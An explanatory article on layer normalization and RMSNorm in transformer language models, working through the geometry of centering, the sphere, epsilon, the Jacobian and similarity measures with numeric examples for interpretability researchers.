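# Layer normalization as a geometric operation: centering, the sphere and the learned gain when reading a transformer's internals

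## What layer normalization is and where it sits in a transformer

Layer normalization is an operation in a neural network that shifts and rescales a list of numbers so that their average is zero and their spread is one, then multiplies each by a learned factor. Nearly all large language models apply it, or a simpler variant named RMSNorm, dozens of times to every piece of text they process. Engineers use it to keep training stable. It also matters to interpretability researchers, who study what a trained model computes. In most models, every part receives its input through a normalization, so the numbers a researcher records from the model's internals differ from the numbers its parts work on.

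### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A table of learned vectors, the embedding, gives each token a starting vector, which is an ordered list of d numbers called coordinates. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each token has its own running sum, and the value of that sum at a given depth is the residual vector. The width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but four coordinates are enough to check the arithmetic by hand.

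Two kinds of block add to the residual stream, usually in alternation. An attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can draw on, scores how well the query matches each key, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of value vectors from those tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. One matrix produces a number for each of the block's neurons, a nonlinear function transforms those numbers, and a second matrix turns them back into a vector of width d. In both kinds of block, the reading weights are the matrix that acts on input from the stream, and the writing weights are the matrix whose output is added to the stream. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the residual vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model's probabilities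 for the next token are the exponentiated logits divided by their sum.

Suppose the embedding is (4, 2, 0, 1), an attention block adds (3, 0, 2, −1) and an MLP block adds (2, 1, 1, 1). The residual vector is then x = (9, 3, 3, 1). Its first coordinate, 9, is the sum of 4 from the embedding, 3 from attention and 2 from the MLP. Being able to separate these contributions is much of the residual stream's appeal for interpretability.

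In some recent designs, a plain sum no longer describes the residual stream exactly, because earlier contributions are mixed on their way to later blocks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model series, describes a stream widened to several parallel vectors per token. Each block reads a weighted combination of these vectors. Between blocks, a matrix mixes them. Its entries are non-negative, and each of its rows and columns adds up to one.

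### Four operations on vectors

A neuron takes the dot product of its input and its reading weights, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. If the input is x = (9, 3, 3, 1) and the weights are w = (0, 1, 1, 0), the dot product is 3 + 3 = 6. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, where length is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates. Here x has length 10 and w has length 1.41, so the cosine is 0.42. The cosine compares only directions, and is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between two vectors. Here x − w is (9, 2, 2, 1), so the distance is 9.49. The orthogonal projection of x onto w is the multiple of w closest to x, which is (0, 3, 3, 0). The remainder, (9, 0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to w.

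### The two formulas

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to shorten training. The established method, batch normalization, standardized each neuron's input with statistics from a batch of training examples, which made it dependent on the batch size and awkward for recurrent networks, which handle sequences of varying length one step at a time. Their replacement takes its statistics from a single example, across all the coordinates of a layer. For a residual vector x, LayerNorm computes

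μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

s = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / s + bᵢ

The mean μ and the scale s are computed separately for each token at each depth. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors that all tokens share. Apart from the tiny constant ε, s is the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that this standard deviation is zero when all coordinates are equal, so the division would fail without ε. The examples below leave ε out.

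The vector x = (9, 3, 3, 1) has mean 4. Subtracting the mean leaves (5, −1, −1, −3), whose squares average 9. Dividing by the square root, 3, gives the normalized vector (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1). A gain of (1, 3, 3, 1) with zero bias then turns this into (1.67, −1, −1, −1).

RMSNorm skips the mean and, in its usual form, the bias. It divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

r = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε )

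RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / r

For the same x, the squared coordinates average 25, so r is 5. Dividing x by r gives (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2), and applying the same gain gives (1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 0.2). The middle coordinates are positive here and negative under LayerNorm, because their original value, 3, is above zero but below the mean of 4. If a vector's coordinates already average zero, the two operations give the same result except for the bias.

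Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed this variant in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesizing that the benefit came from the rescaling and that models could do without the mean subtraction. Across several tasks they found comparable quality and 7 to 64% less running time. In one recurrent English–German translation model, a thousand training steps took 501 seconds with RMSNorm and 665 with LayerNorm, with translation scores of 22.4 and 22.6 respectively. Those models were small by present standards, and the savings depended heavily on the software. Even so, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), the LLaMA family and most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. LayerNorm remains in older models, including GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia, which Gupta and colleagues studied.

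In the original proposal, Ba and colleagues normalized the inputs to neurons after applying the weight matrix, whereas a transformer typically normalizes the residual vector before applying the reading weights. In both arrangements, doubling the input vector leaves the output unchanged, because the scale it is divided by doubles too. But Ba and colleagues remarked that a network that normalizes only before the weights is no longer invariant to the size of the weights. So in a transformer, the length of a neuron's reading weights affects what the neuron receives, but the length of the residual vector does not.

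### Placement

The original Transformer (2017) and BERT (2018), a widely used text model, normalize after each addition, an arrangement called post-norm. Each block reads the residual vector directly and adds its output to it, and the normalized sum replaces the old vector. Most later language models use pre-norm, which normalizes before each block instead. The block reads a normalized copy of the residual vector and adds its output to the original. Pre-norm needs one extra normalization just before the unembedding, because otherwise the final sum would reach it unnormalized. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) describes both arrangements step by step.

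Researchers switched to pre-norm because it made training easier. Xiong and colleagues showed that in a freshly initialized post-norm model, the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, are large near the output. Post-norm models therefore need a warm-up period with very small adjustments. Their German–English translation model scored only 8.45 without warm-up, compared with about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

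The change to pre-norm also made internals easier to read because, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, normalization in a pre-norm model never acts on the residual stream itself. A post-norm model that arrived at the sum (9, 3, 3, 1) would normalize it to (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1) before applying the gain and bias, and pass the result on. Every earlier contribution would be centered and divided by 3, and the next block's normalization would rescale them again by a different number. Leela, the chess network studied in that paper, still uses a modified version of post-norm.

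According to *MXNorm* (2026), pre-norm models with RMSNorm apply it immediately before the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and again immediately before the MLP's input matrices. All the heads of an attention block (the units that attend in parallel) therefore share one normalized vector per token. GPT-2 XL, a pre-norm model with 48 layers, has two normalizations per layer and one before the unembedding, 97 in all.

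Pre-norm has its own drawback, since nothing limits the growth of the running sum. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the known problems: deeper layers contribute less and less, and a few activations become enormous. One remedy is to normalize a block's output as well as its input, an arrangement that *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls Peri-LN and others call sandwich normalization. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses this arrangement, with the gain of the output normalization starting at 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. RMSNorm with a gain of one produces vectors of length √d. With four coordinates and sixteen layers, each block would therefore begin training by adding a vector of length 2 × ¼ = 0.5, however large its raw output. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*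 (2026) classes Gemma 1 as plain pre-norm and Gemma 2, 3 and 4 as normalizing on both sides. In models that normalize on both sides, the writing weights alone no longer determine a block's contribution, because the block's output is also divided by a number that differs for each token before it is added to the stream.

Many current models also normalize queries and keys inside the attention block. The dot product of a query and a key equals the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both lengths, so long queries and keys produce extreme scores, which can destabilize training. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use this technique (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*), as does Gemma 3, which also has output normalizations (*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, 2026). But the lengths carry information. A longer query sharpens its token's attention, and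 a longer key increases the magnitude of its token's scores with every query. When Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths among tokens in small models of 190 million parameters, the prediction loss rose by 0.188 in the model without this normalization and by only 0.00012 in the model with it, because the normalized model had almost no length differences to shuffle.

With N for a normalization and F for an attention or MLP block, the arrangements are:

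| Arrangement | New residual vector | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | N(x + F(x)) | original Transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | x + F(N(x)) | GPT-2, Gemma 1, Qwen3.5-4B |
| Input and output | x + N₂(F(N₁(x))) | Gemma 2, 3 and 4, Arcee Trinity Large |
| Queries and keys | varies by model, since these normalizations sit inside the attention block and leave open where the others stand | Gemma 3, OLMo 3, Qwen 3 |

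### Why the division stays after training

Batch normalization can be removed as a separate step once a model is trained. Elhage and colleagues explain that the trained network uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance, so the operation is a fixed linear map plus a constant. An engineer can fold it into the neighbouring weights, and an interpreter then doesn't have to account for it separately.

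LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute their statistics separately for every token, both in training and in use. A second token with residual vector (5, 3, 5, 3) has a mean of 4, like (9, 3, 3, 1), but its scale is 1 instead of 3, so no single divisor is right for both tokens. Dividing both by 2 would make the second token's normalized vector half as long as it should be and the first token's 1.5 times as long. Neighbouring weights can absorb the gain, the bias and the mean subtraction, because these steps are the same for all tokens (the mean itself varies, but subtracting it is a fixed linear operation). They can't absorb the division, because the divisor changes from token to token.

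Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the scale with a constant throughout the GPT-2 family. Doing so everywhere at once damaged the models irreparably, so they removed one normalization at a time and retrained briefly after each removal. This produced slightly different models, so anyone who wants to understand a model as released still has to account for the division.

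### From the stream to a component's input

The neuron from the earlier example has reading weights (0, 1, 1, 0), and the residual vector is (9, 3, 3, 1). Their dot product is 6, which may suggest that the token excites the neuron. But in a pre-norm model with LayerNorm and the gain (1, 3, 3, 1), the neuron receives −2. With RMSNorm and the same gain, it receives 3.6. Doubling the residual vector raises the direct dot product to 12 but doesn't change what the neuron receives under either normalization.

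The same gap exists for any direction that a researcher finds in the residual stream, whether by taking the difference in activations between two groups of prompts or by using the weights of a classifier trained on activations. Before treating the direction as something the model uses, the researcher has to check what remains of it, and how strong it is, after the mean subtraction, the division and the gain.

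## The geometry step by step: a plane, a sphere and what is discarded

In its first two steps, LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a residual vector, which moves the vector onto a plane, and then divides by the scale, which moves it onto a sphere inside that plane. Many different residual vectors end up at the same point on the sphere, so a component that reads the result receives the same input for all of them.

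### Subtracting the mean

The vector x = (3, 3, 1, 1) has mean 2, so LayerNorm subtracts (2, 2, 2, 2) from it, leaving (1, 1, −1, −1). The subtracted vector is the orthogonal projection of x onto the all-ones direction. The unit vector in that direction is 1̂ = (½, ½, ½, ½), and the dot product x·1̂ is 4, so the projection is 4 times 1̂, or (2, 2, 2, 2).

The same holds for any vector and any width d. The dot product x·1̂ is the sum of the coordinates divided by √d, and each coordinate of 1̂ is 1/√d. Each coordinate of (x·1̂)1̂ is therefore the sum divided by d, which is the mean. So coordinate centering is the operation

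Πx = x − (x·1̂)1̂

As a matrix, Π has 1 − 1/d on the diagonal and −1/d everywhere else (¾ and −¼ in four dimensions). Applying it a second time changes nothing, because a centered vector already has a mean of zero.

The coordinates of the centered vector always add up to zero. The vectors with this property form a plane, meaning a flat set that passes through the origin and has one dimension fewer than the whole space. The all-ones direction is perpendicular to this plane, and Πx is the point on the plane closest to x. Because the removed part is perpendicular to Πx, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of x, here 16 + 4 = 20.

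In this example, centering removes four fifths of the squared length. Trained models seldom produce vectors that lose this much. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the all-ones direction and the vectors about to be normalized. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the angle averaged about 90 degrees with little spread, so centering removed almost nothing.

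*New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) described the projection as part of a common framework for several normalization methods. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) derived it for transformers by showing that the centered vector is perpendicular to the all-ones vector. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) then showed that the subtracted vector is the projection onto 1̂. Molina and Sun's group both made this last point before Gupta and colleagues, who present it as new.

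### Dividing by the scale

The scale equals the centered vector's length divided by √d:

s = |Πx| / √d

Dividing a vector by its own length would give it length 1, so dividing by s gives it length √d. The normalized vector is

x̂ = Πx / s = √d · Πx / |Πx|

Despite the similar notation, x̂ has length √d and 1̂ has length 1. In the example, (1, 1, −1, −1) has scale 1, so dividing by the scale leaves it unchanged, with length 2 = √4.

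Multiplying x by 10 gives (30, 30, 10, 10), which has mean 20, centered vector (10, 10, −10, −10) and scale 10, so the normalized vector is again (1, 1, −1, −1). Adding 7 to every coordinate of x gives (10, 10, 8, 8), which has mean 9 and the same centered vector as x, and therefore the same normalized vector. In general, x and ax + c1̂ have the same normalized vector for any positive a, because centering removes c1̂ and dividing by the scale cancels a.

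Sun and colleagues state this rule for every real a, but it fails for negative numbers and zero. The vector −x = (−3, −3, −1, −1) normalizes to (−1, −1, 1, 1), the opposite point of the sphere, and with a = 0 the scale is zero. Brody and colleagues give the correct version, showing that LayerNorm sends every vector in the two-dimensional subspace containing x and the all-ones direction to one of two opposite points, except vectors with all coordinates equal, for which the division is undefined without ε.

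### The shape of the result

The coordinates of a normalized vector sum to 0 and their squares sum to d, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) writes out. Any vector that meets both conditions is a possible result, because it already has mean 0 and scale 1, so the first two steps leave it unchanged. Each condition removes one dimension, so the possible results form a (d−2)-dimensional sphere of radius √d inside the (d−1)-dimensional plane.

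With three coordinates, the plane is two-dimensional and the sphere is a circle. With four, the plane is a three-dimensional space and the sphere is the surface of a ball of radius 2. The ball is easier to picture if we measure each vector along four perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each scaled to length 1. The vector (9, 3, 3, 1) then becomes (8, 4, 4, 2), where 8 is the component in the all-ones direction. Centering drops the 8 and leaves (4, 4, 2), a three-dimensional vector of length 6. Dividing by the scale, 3, gives (1.33, 1.33, 0.67), a point at distance 2 from the origin.

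Published counts of the dimensions differ. Sun and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) give d−2. Molina describes the surface of a (d−1)-dimensional hypersphere, and Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, gets a (d−1)-dimensional ellipsoid. Part of the disagreement is about convention. Mathematicians count the dimensions of a sphere's surface, so the surface of a three-dimensional ball is a two-dimensional sphere. Molina's number is right if it refers to the space that the sphere sits in, but one too high by the mathematical convention. Riechers keeps ε in the formula, so the results also fill the inside of the sphere, and he counts the dimensions of that solid. Without ε, d−2 is correct, because vectors that share a result differ in only two ways, their mean and their scale.

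RMSNorm imposes only the second equation. Its results form a (d−1)-dimensional sphere of radius √d in the full space, as Zhang and colleagues note. LayerNorm's sphere is the slice of it that lies in the plane, as the equator is a slice of the globe's surface. For x = (3, 3, 1, 1), the root mean square is 2.24 and RMSNorm gives (1.34, 1.34, 0.45, 0.45), again a vector of length 2. RMSNorm is invariant to scaling, so 10x gives the same result. It is not invariant to shifts, because it doesn't subtract the mean. Adding 7 to each entry of x gives (10, 10, 8, 8), which RMSNorm maps to (1.10, 1.10, 0.88, 0.88).

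Both operations, before the gain, send a vector to the nearest point of their sphere. The gain afterwards stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid.

### The effect of ε

The examples so far leave out the constant ε, which PyTorch, a widely used software library, sets to 10⁻⁵ by default. Riechers derives a formula for the normalized vector that includes it:

√d · Πx / √(|Πx|² + dε)

The denominator is now slightly larger than the length of the centered vector. The result keeps its direction but falls slightly short of √d, which places it just inside the sphere. How far inside depends on how the centered vector's length compares with √(dε), which is 0.0063 for four coordinates. For scaled-down copies of x = (3, 3, 1, 1), the formula gives:

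| Input | Length of centered vector | Length after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1.99999 |
| x/10 | 0.2 | 1.999 |
| x/100 | 0.02 | 1.91 |
| x/1000 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

A long residual vector can show the effect too, if nearly all of its length lies in the all-ones direction. The vector (100.001, 100.001, 99.999, 99.999) has length 200, but its centered vector has length 0.002, so LayerNorm also scales it to length 0.60. When all coordinates are equal, LayerNorm returns the zero vector before adding the bias.

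Shift invariance remains exact because centering removes the shift before ε is added, but scale invariance becomes approximate. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that multiplying the input by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c², so 10x lands slightly closer to the sphere than x does. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) shows that multiplying the input by any factor of 1 or more moves the output by at most √d · ε/(2σ²) times the largest gain, where σ is the standard deviation of the original coordinates without ε. For x = (3, 3, 1, 1) and a gain of one, this limit is 0.00001.

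A researcher can ignore ε for most residual vectors. It matters when activations are tiny, as they can be in a model initialized with very small weights. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ε dominates the divisor once the variance falls below it, and therefore compares the usual value of 10⁻⁵ with 10⁻¹².

### How small changes pass through

Each block adds something to the residual stream, and an interpreter often wants to know how much that addition changes what later components receive. For small additions, we can calculate this from the derivative of the normalization. We again leave out ε, and let δ be a small change to x.

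Because Π is linear, the centered vector changes by Πδ. The scale changes as well. Its square is |Πx|²/d, and differentiating both sides gives

2s · (change in s) = (2/d)(Πx·δ)

Dividing by 2s, and using x̂ = Πx/s, shows that the scale changes by (x̂·δ)/d. The quotient rule combines the two changes:

change in x̂ = (1/s) (Πδ − x̂(x̂·δ)/d)

Written as a matrix that acts on δ, this is the Jacobian, the table of all the partial derivatives:

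J = (1/s) (Π − x̂x̂ᵀ/d)

The term x̂x̂ᵀ/d is the projection onto the direction of x̂, since x̂ has squared length d. So J removes two perpendicular components from δ, one along 1̂ and one along x̂, and divides the rest by the scale. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) writes J equivalently as two projections applied in turn. Centering removes any change along 1̂. A small change along x̂ only changes the centered vector's length, and the division cancels that. The remaining changes move the point along the surface of the sphere.

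Suppose a block raises the first coordinate of x = (3, 3, 1, 1) by 0.04. The change (0.04, 0, 0, 0) is the sum of three perpendicular parts:

- (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), in the all-ones direction
- (0.01, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01), in the direction of x̂
- (0.02, −0.02, 0, 0), perpendicular to both

Only the last part passes through the normalization. With a scale of 1, J gives a predicted change in the normalized vector of (0.02, −0.02, 0, 0), and the exact calculation gives (0.0197, −0.0199, 0.0001, 0.0001). The block wrote only to the first coordinate, but in the vector that later components read, the second coordinate falls by about as much as the first rises. If the residual vector is 10x, the scale is 10 and the same addition has a tenth of the effect. Dividing by a scale below 1 magnifies the change.

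These predictions hold only for small changes. Adding −2 times (1, 1, −1, −1) to x is a change purely along x̂, which should have no effect according to J. But the sum is (1, 1, 3, 3), which normalizes to (−1, −1, 1, 1), because the change was large enough to carry the centered vector through the origin to the other side.

The two vanishing directions appeared in work on batch normalization before researchers applied them to transformers. *A theoretical framework for deep locally connected ReLU network* (2018) gives the equivalent result for a vector of one neuron's values across a batch. Xiong and colleagues later calculated the derivative of LayerNorm explicitly for their study of warm-up.

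So far, J has mainly been used to explain training problems. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) prove in *KiteNorm* that LayerNorm can magnify a small change by at most the largest gain divided by the scale. In a post-norm model, the gradient passes through a LayerNorm derivative after every block, so large scales can shrink it repeatedly until little remains. Their training method therefore penalizes the model whenever the variance entering a post-norm LayerNorm exceeds 1.

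With ε included, LayerNorm no longer completely removes changes along x̂. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the corrected derivative, in which the projection onto x̂ is multiplied by σ²/(σ² + ε). For x = (3, 3, 1, 1), that factor is 0.99999, so about 1/100,000 of a change along x̂ remains. ε also limits how much LayerNorm can magnify a small change. With a gain of one, the limit is 1/√ε, or about 316 for the default setting.

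### What the gain and bias can't restore

Multiplying the normalized vector by the scale and adding the mean to every coordinate gives back the original vector. From (1, 1, −1, −1), a scale of 1 and a mean of 2 give (3, 3, 1, 1), while a scale of 10 and a mean of 20 give (30, 30, 10, 10). Sun and colleagues state this decomposition for any vector. LayerNorm passes on only the normalized vector and discards the mean and scale, which in the rotated axes correspond to one coordinate and the length of the rest.

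Gupta and colleagues argue that the learned gain and bias can't undo this, unlike in batch normalization. Batch normalization uses one mean and one standard deviation for each coordinate, or 2d numbers. The gain and bias also contain 2d numbers, so a model can restore the original vectors by learning a gain equal to the standard deviations and a bias equal to the means. LayerNorm calculates a new mean and scale for every vector. A model processes far more than d vectors in training, so the discarded numbers greatly outnumber the 2d learned ones.

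Their conclusion is right, but counting parameters doesn't establish it. The gain and bias can't restore the original vectors in general because normalization can send different vectors to the same point, and no later calculation on that point alone can separate them. For example, x = (3, 3, 1, 1) and 10x have the same normalized vector, so no gain and bias can recover both. By the counting argument, recovery should be possible here, since the two vectors have two means and two scales, four numbers in all, while the gain and bias have eight parameters. Counting can also wrongly suggest that recovery is impossible. If a million vectors all had mean 4 and scale 3, a gain of 3 and a bias of 4 in every coordinate would restore every one of them.

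In a pre-norm model, however, the length stays in the residual stream, so it may still affect the next block's input even though normalization removes it from the current one's. Suppose a block responds to x by adding (1, −1, 0, 0). It receives the same input for 10x, so it adds the same vector, provided any other tokens it attends to are the same. The sums are (4, 2, 1, 1) and (31, 29, 10, 10), which normalize to (1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82) and (1.10, 0.90, −1.00, −1.00). These differ because the addition changed the direction of the shorter vector much more.

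The component in the all-ones direction never returns in this way. Centering is linear, so centering a sum gives the sum of the centered parts, and whatever a block writes in the all-ones direction stays separate from the rest. If every part of the model, including the unembedding, reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, what is written in that direction has no effect on the output. Adding 7 to every coordinate of the residual vector at any depth then changes no logit, apart from rounding errors. With RMSNorm, the same addition changes the vector's direction and usually the output.

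Different texts can still be told apart inside a model after normalization discards these two numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting weights, and the result still holds after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. Normalization merges vectors only if they lie on the same two-dimensional half-plane, which consists of all positive multiples of one centered vector plus any multiple of the all-ones vector. The full space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and prompts supply only a finite number of points that could fall on that half-plane. The paper also reports billions of comparisons across six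 language models, in which no two prompts had the same vector.

They also recovered prompts from the vectors at a given layer by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the model reproduced the recorded vector. That search requires running the whole model repeatedly, which a neuron in the next MLP block cannot do.

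## Measuring similarity: what centering does to cosine and Euclidean distance

Researchers often center residual vectors before comparing them, but "centering" can mean two operations. Coordinate centering subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, and LayerNorm does this to every vector it receives. Dataset centering subtracts the average vector of a dataset from every vector, which centers the collection at the origin. Neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm does this, so researchers always add it as a separate step.

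The following four vectors show the difference:

- p₁ = (4, −2, 2, −4)
- p₂ = (2, −4, 4, −2)
- p₃ = (4, −4, 2, −2)
- p₄ = (2, −2, 4, −4)

The coordinates of each vector add up to zero, so coordinate centering leaves all four unchanged. Their average is (3, −3, 3, −3), which has length 6, while each vector is 2 away from it. Dataset centering subtracts this average and leaves (1, 1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). The cosine of p₁ and p₂ falls from 0.8 to −1. Their distance remains 4, because dataset centering subtracts the same vector from every point and so never changes a Euclidean distance. Coordinate centering can change one, because the amount it subtracts depends on the vector.

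### Coordinate centering

Any vector x is the sum of its centered version x′ and m_x times the all-ones vector, where m_x is the mean of its coordinates. The all-ones vector has squared length d and is perpendicular to every centered vector. When we multiply out the dot product of two vectors x and y, the mixed terms therefore vanish. The same happens with the squared length of x − y. This gives two identities:

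x·y = x′·y′ + d · m_x · m_y

|x − y|² = |x′ − y′|² + d · (m_x − m_y)²

The last term of the second identity is never negative, so coordinate centering never increases the distance between two vectors. The last term of the first identity can be positive or negative, and centering also shortens the vectors, so their cosine can rise or fall.

The vectors x = (3, 3, 1, 1), y = (3, 1, 3, 1) and z = (−1, −3, −1, −3) have means 2, 2 and −2. Centering turns x into (1, 1, −1, −1) and both y and z into (1, −1, 1, −1).

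| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| y and z | −0.6 | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| x and z | −0.8 | 0 | 72 | 8 |

Before centering, y looks similar to x and nearly opposite to z. But y and z differ only by the same constant, 4, in every coordinate, so a component that reads them through LayerNorm receives the same input for both. The similarity between x and y came entirely from their shared mean of 2.

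How much a cosine changes depends on the angle α between each vector and the all-ones direction. Dividing the first identity by the lengths of x and y gives

cos(x, y) = cos α_x · cos α_y + sin α_x · sin α_y · cos(x′, y′)

For x and y, both angles are 26.6 degrees. The first term is then 0.8, and the second is 0.2 times the centered cosine, which is 0. If both angles were 90 degrees, the first term would be zero and centering would leave the cosine unchanged.

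The cosine between two vectors after coordinate centering is their Pearson correlation, the standard statistic for how closely two lists of numbers vary together. The correlation formula subtracts each list's mean, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the Euclidean lengths of both centered lists. Computing a correlation between two activation vectors therefore already includes coordinate centering.

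LayerNorm next divides by the scale. This doesn't affect the cosine, but it does affect distances. All normalized vectors have squared length d, so

|x̂ − ŷ|² = d + d − 2 x̂·ŷ = 2d · (1 − cos(x̂, ŷ))

On the sphere, cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs by similarity in the same order. Off the sphere, they can disagree. For example, (10, −10, 10, −10) has a cosine of 1 with y′ but is 18 away from it, while x′ has a cosine of 0 with y′ but is only 2.83 away. LayerNorm sends (10, −10, 10, −10) and y′ to the same point.

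RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the same formula holds with the original cosine. The vectors y and z keep their cosine of −0.6, and their squared distance on the sphere is 12.8. Coordinate centering would remove a difference that an RMSNorm model can use. With either normalization, the learned gain then changes the cosines.

### How much coordinate centering matters in trained models

Gupta and colleagues found an average angle of about 90 degrees to the all-ones direction in every LayerNorm model except GPT-2 XL, and also in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which never subtract a mean. They also trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm on the same data. The average angle was 90 degrees in both versions at every checkpoint they examined. They conclude that mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm.

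Coordinate centering barely changes the cosine between two token vectors that are nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector. If each is within 2 degrees of perpendicular, the cosine changes by at most 0.0024. The effect is substantial if both are at 60 degrees to the all-ones vector, where two vectors with a centered cosine of 0 have an uncentered cosine of 0.25.

But a few unusual tokens barely affect these averages. Suppose that 1,000 of a million tokens were only 10 degrees from the all-ones direction and the rest were perpendicular to it. The average angle would fall by just 0.08 degrees, and the standard deviation would be about 2.5 degrees. Yet any two of the unusual tokens would have a cosine of at least 0.94, even if LayerNorm sent them to opposite points. Someone studying a particular group of tokens should therefore measure that group's angles.

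The inference from a 90-degree angle to redundancy is weaker. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. With d = 4,096, the cosine between a vector and a random direction is typically around 1/√d, or 0.016, which puts the angle within about 1 degree of 90. Gupta and colleagues found the same average angle for two random directions, and regard this as further evidence that the subtraction is unnecessary. This suggests that the all-ones direction isn't special, but a direction that the model relies on could easily give the same result. Small deviations from 90 degrees can also matter more than they appear to, because a vector at 88 degrees to the all-ones direction has five times as much of its squared length along that direction as along an average one.

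If every component reads through LayerNorm, the angle is even weaker evidence of whether subtracting the mean is useful, because training doesn't reward storing information in a direction that can't affect the output. Comparisons of model quality are better evidence. Zhang and Sennrich found that models do about as well without the subtraction, although Brody and colleagues found a task in which it helps attention.

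### The offset that a dataset shares

Dataset centering usually has a much larger effect. Residual vectors are anisotropic, meaning they point in some directions more than others, and much of this anisotropy comes from an offset they all share.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, use an identity that measures the offset. The average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their average vector plus their variance, which is their average squared distance from that average vector. For p₁ to p₄, this is 40 = 36 + 4, so the offset accounts for 90% of the average squared length. If all the vectors are equally long, this share is also the average cosine over all pairs, counting each vector's pair with itself, so a high average cosine means a large offset.

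The same identity applies to the occurrences of a single word. In the sixth layer of BERT, the average squared length was similar for "once" (494.1) and "winked" (485.6), but the offset contributed 49% of it for "once" (239.9) and 83% for "winked" (404.5). Two occurrences of "winked" therefore tend to have a higher cosine than two occurrences of "once". Across the six models studied, words with a larger offset tended to have a smaller variance. On LayerNorm's sphere, before the gain and bias, this trade-off is exact because the offset's contribution and the variance add up to d.

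In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how the offset changes with depth. For each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they averaged the residual vectors over all its occurrences in a corpus. They computed the center of these 1,000 averages and the typical distance from it. The last column below converts their figures into the cosine between two token vectors that are both at the typical distance from the center and are perpendicular once the offset is subtracted.

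| Model and layer | Length of center | Mean distance from center | Cosine due to the offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.70 |

A cosine of 0.92 between two token averages would thus be unremarkable at the end of GPT-2 but would indicate a strong similarity at the start of Gemma-2. A fixed threshold for "similar" doesn't work across layers or models unless the researcher first removes the offset.

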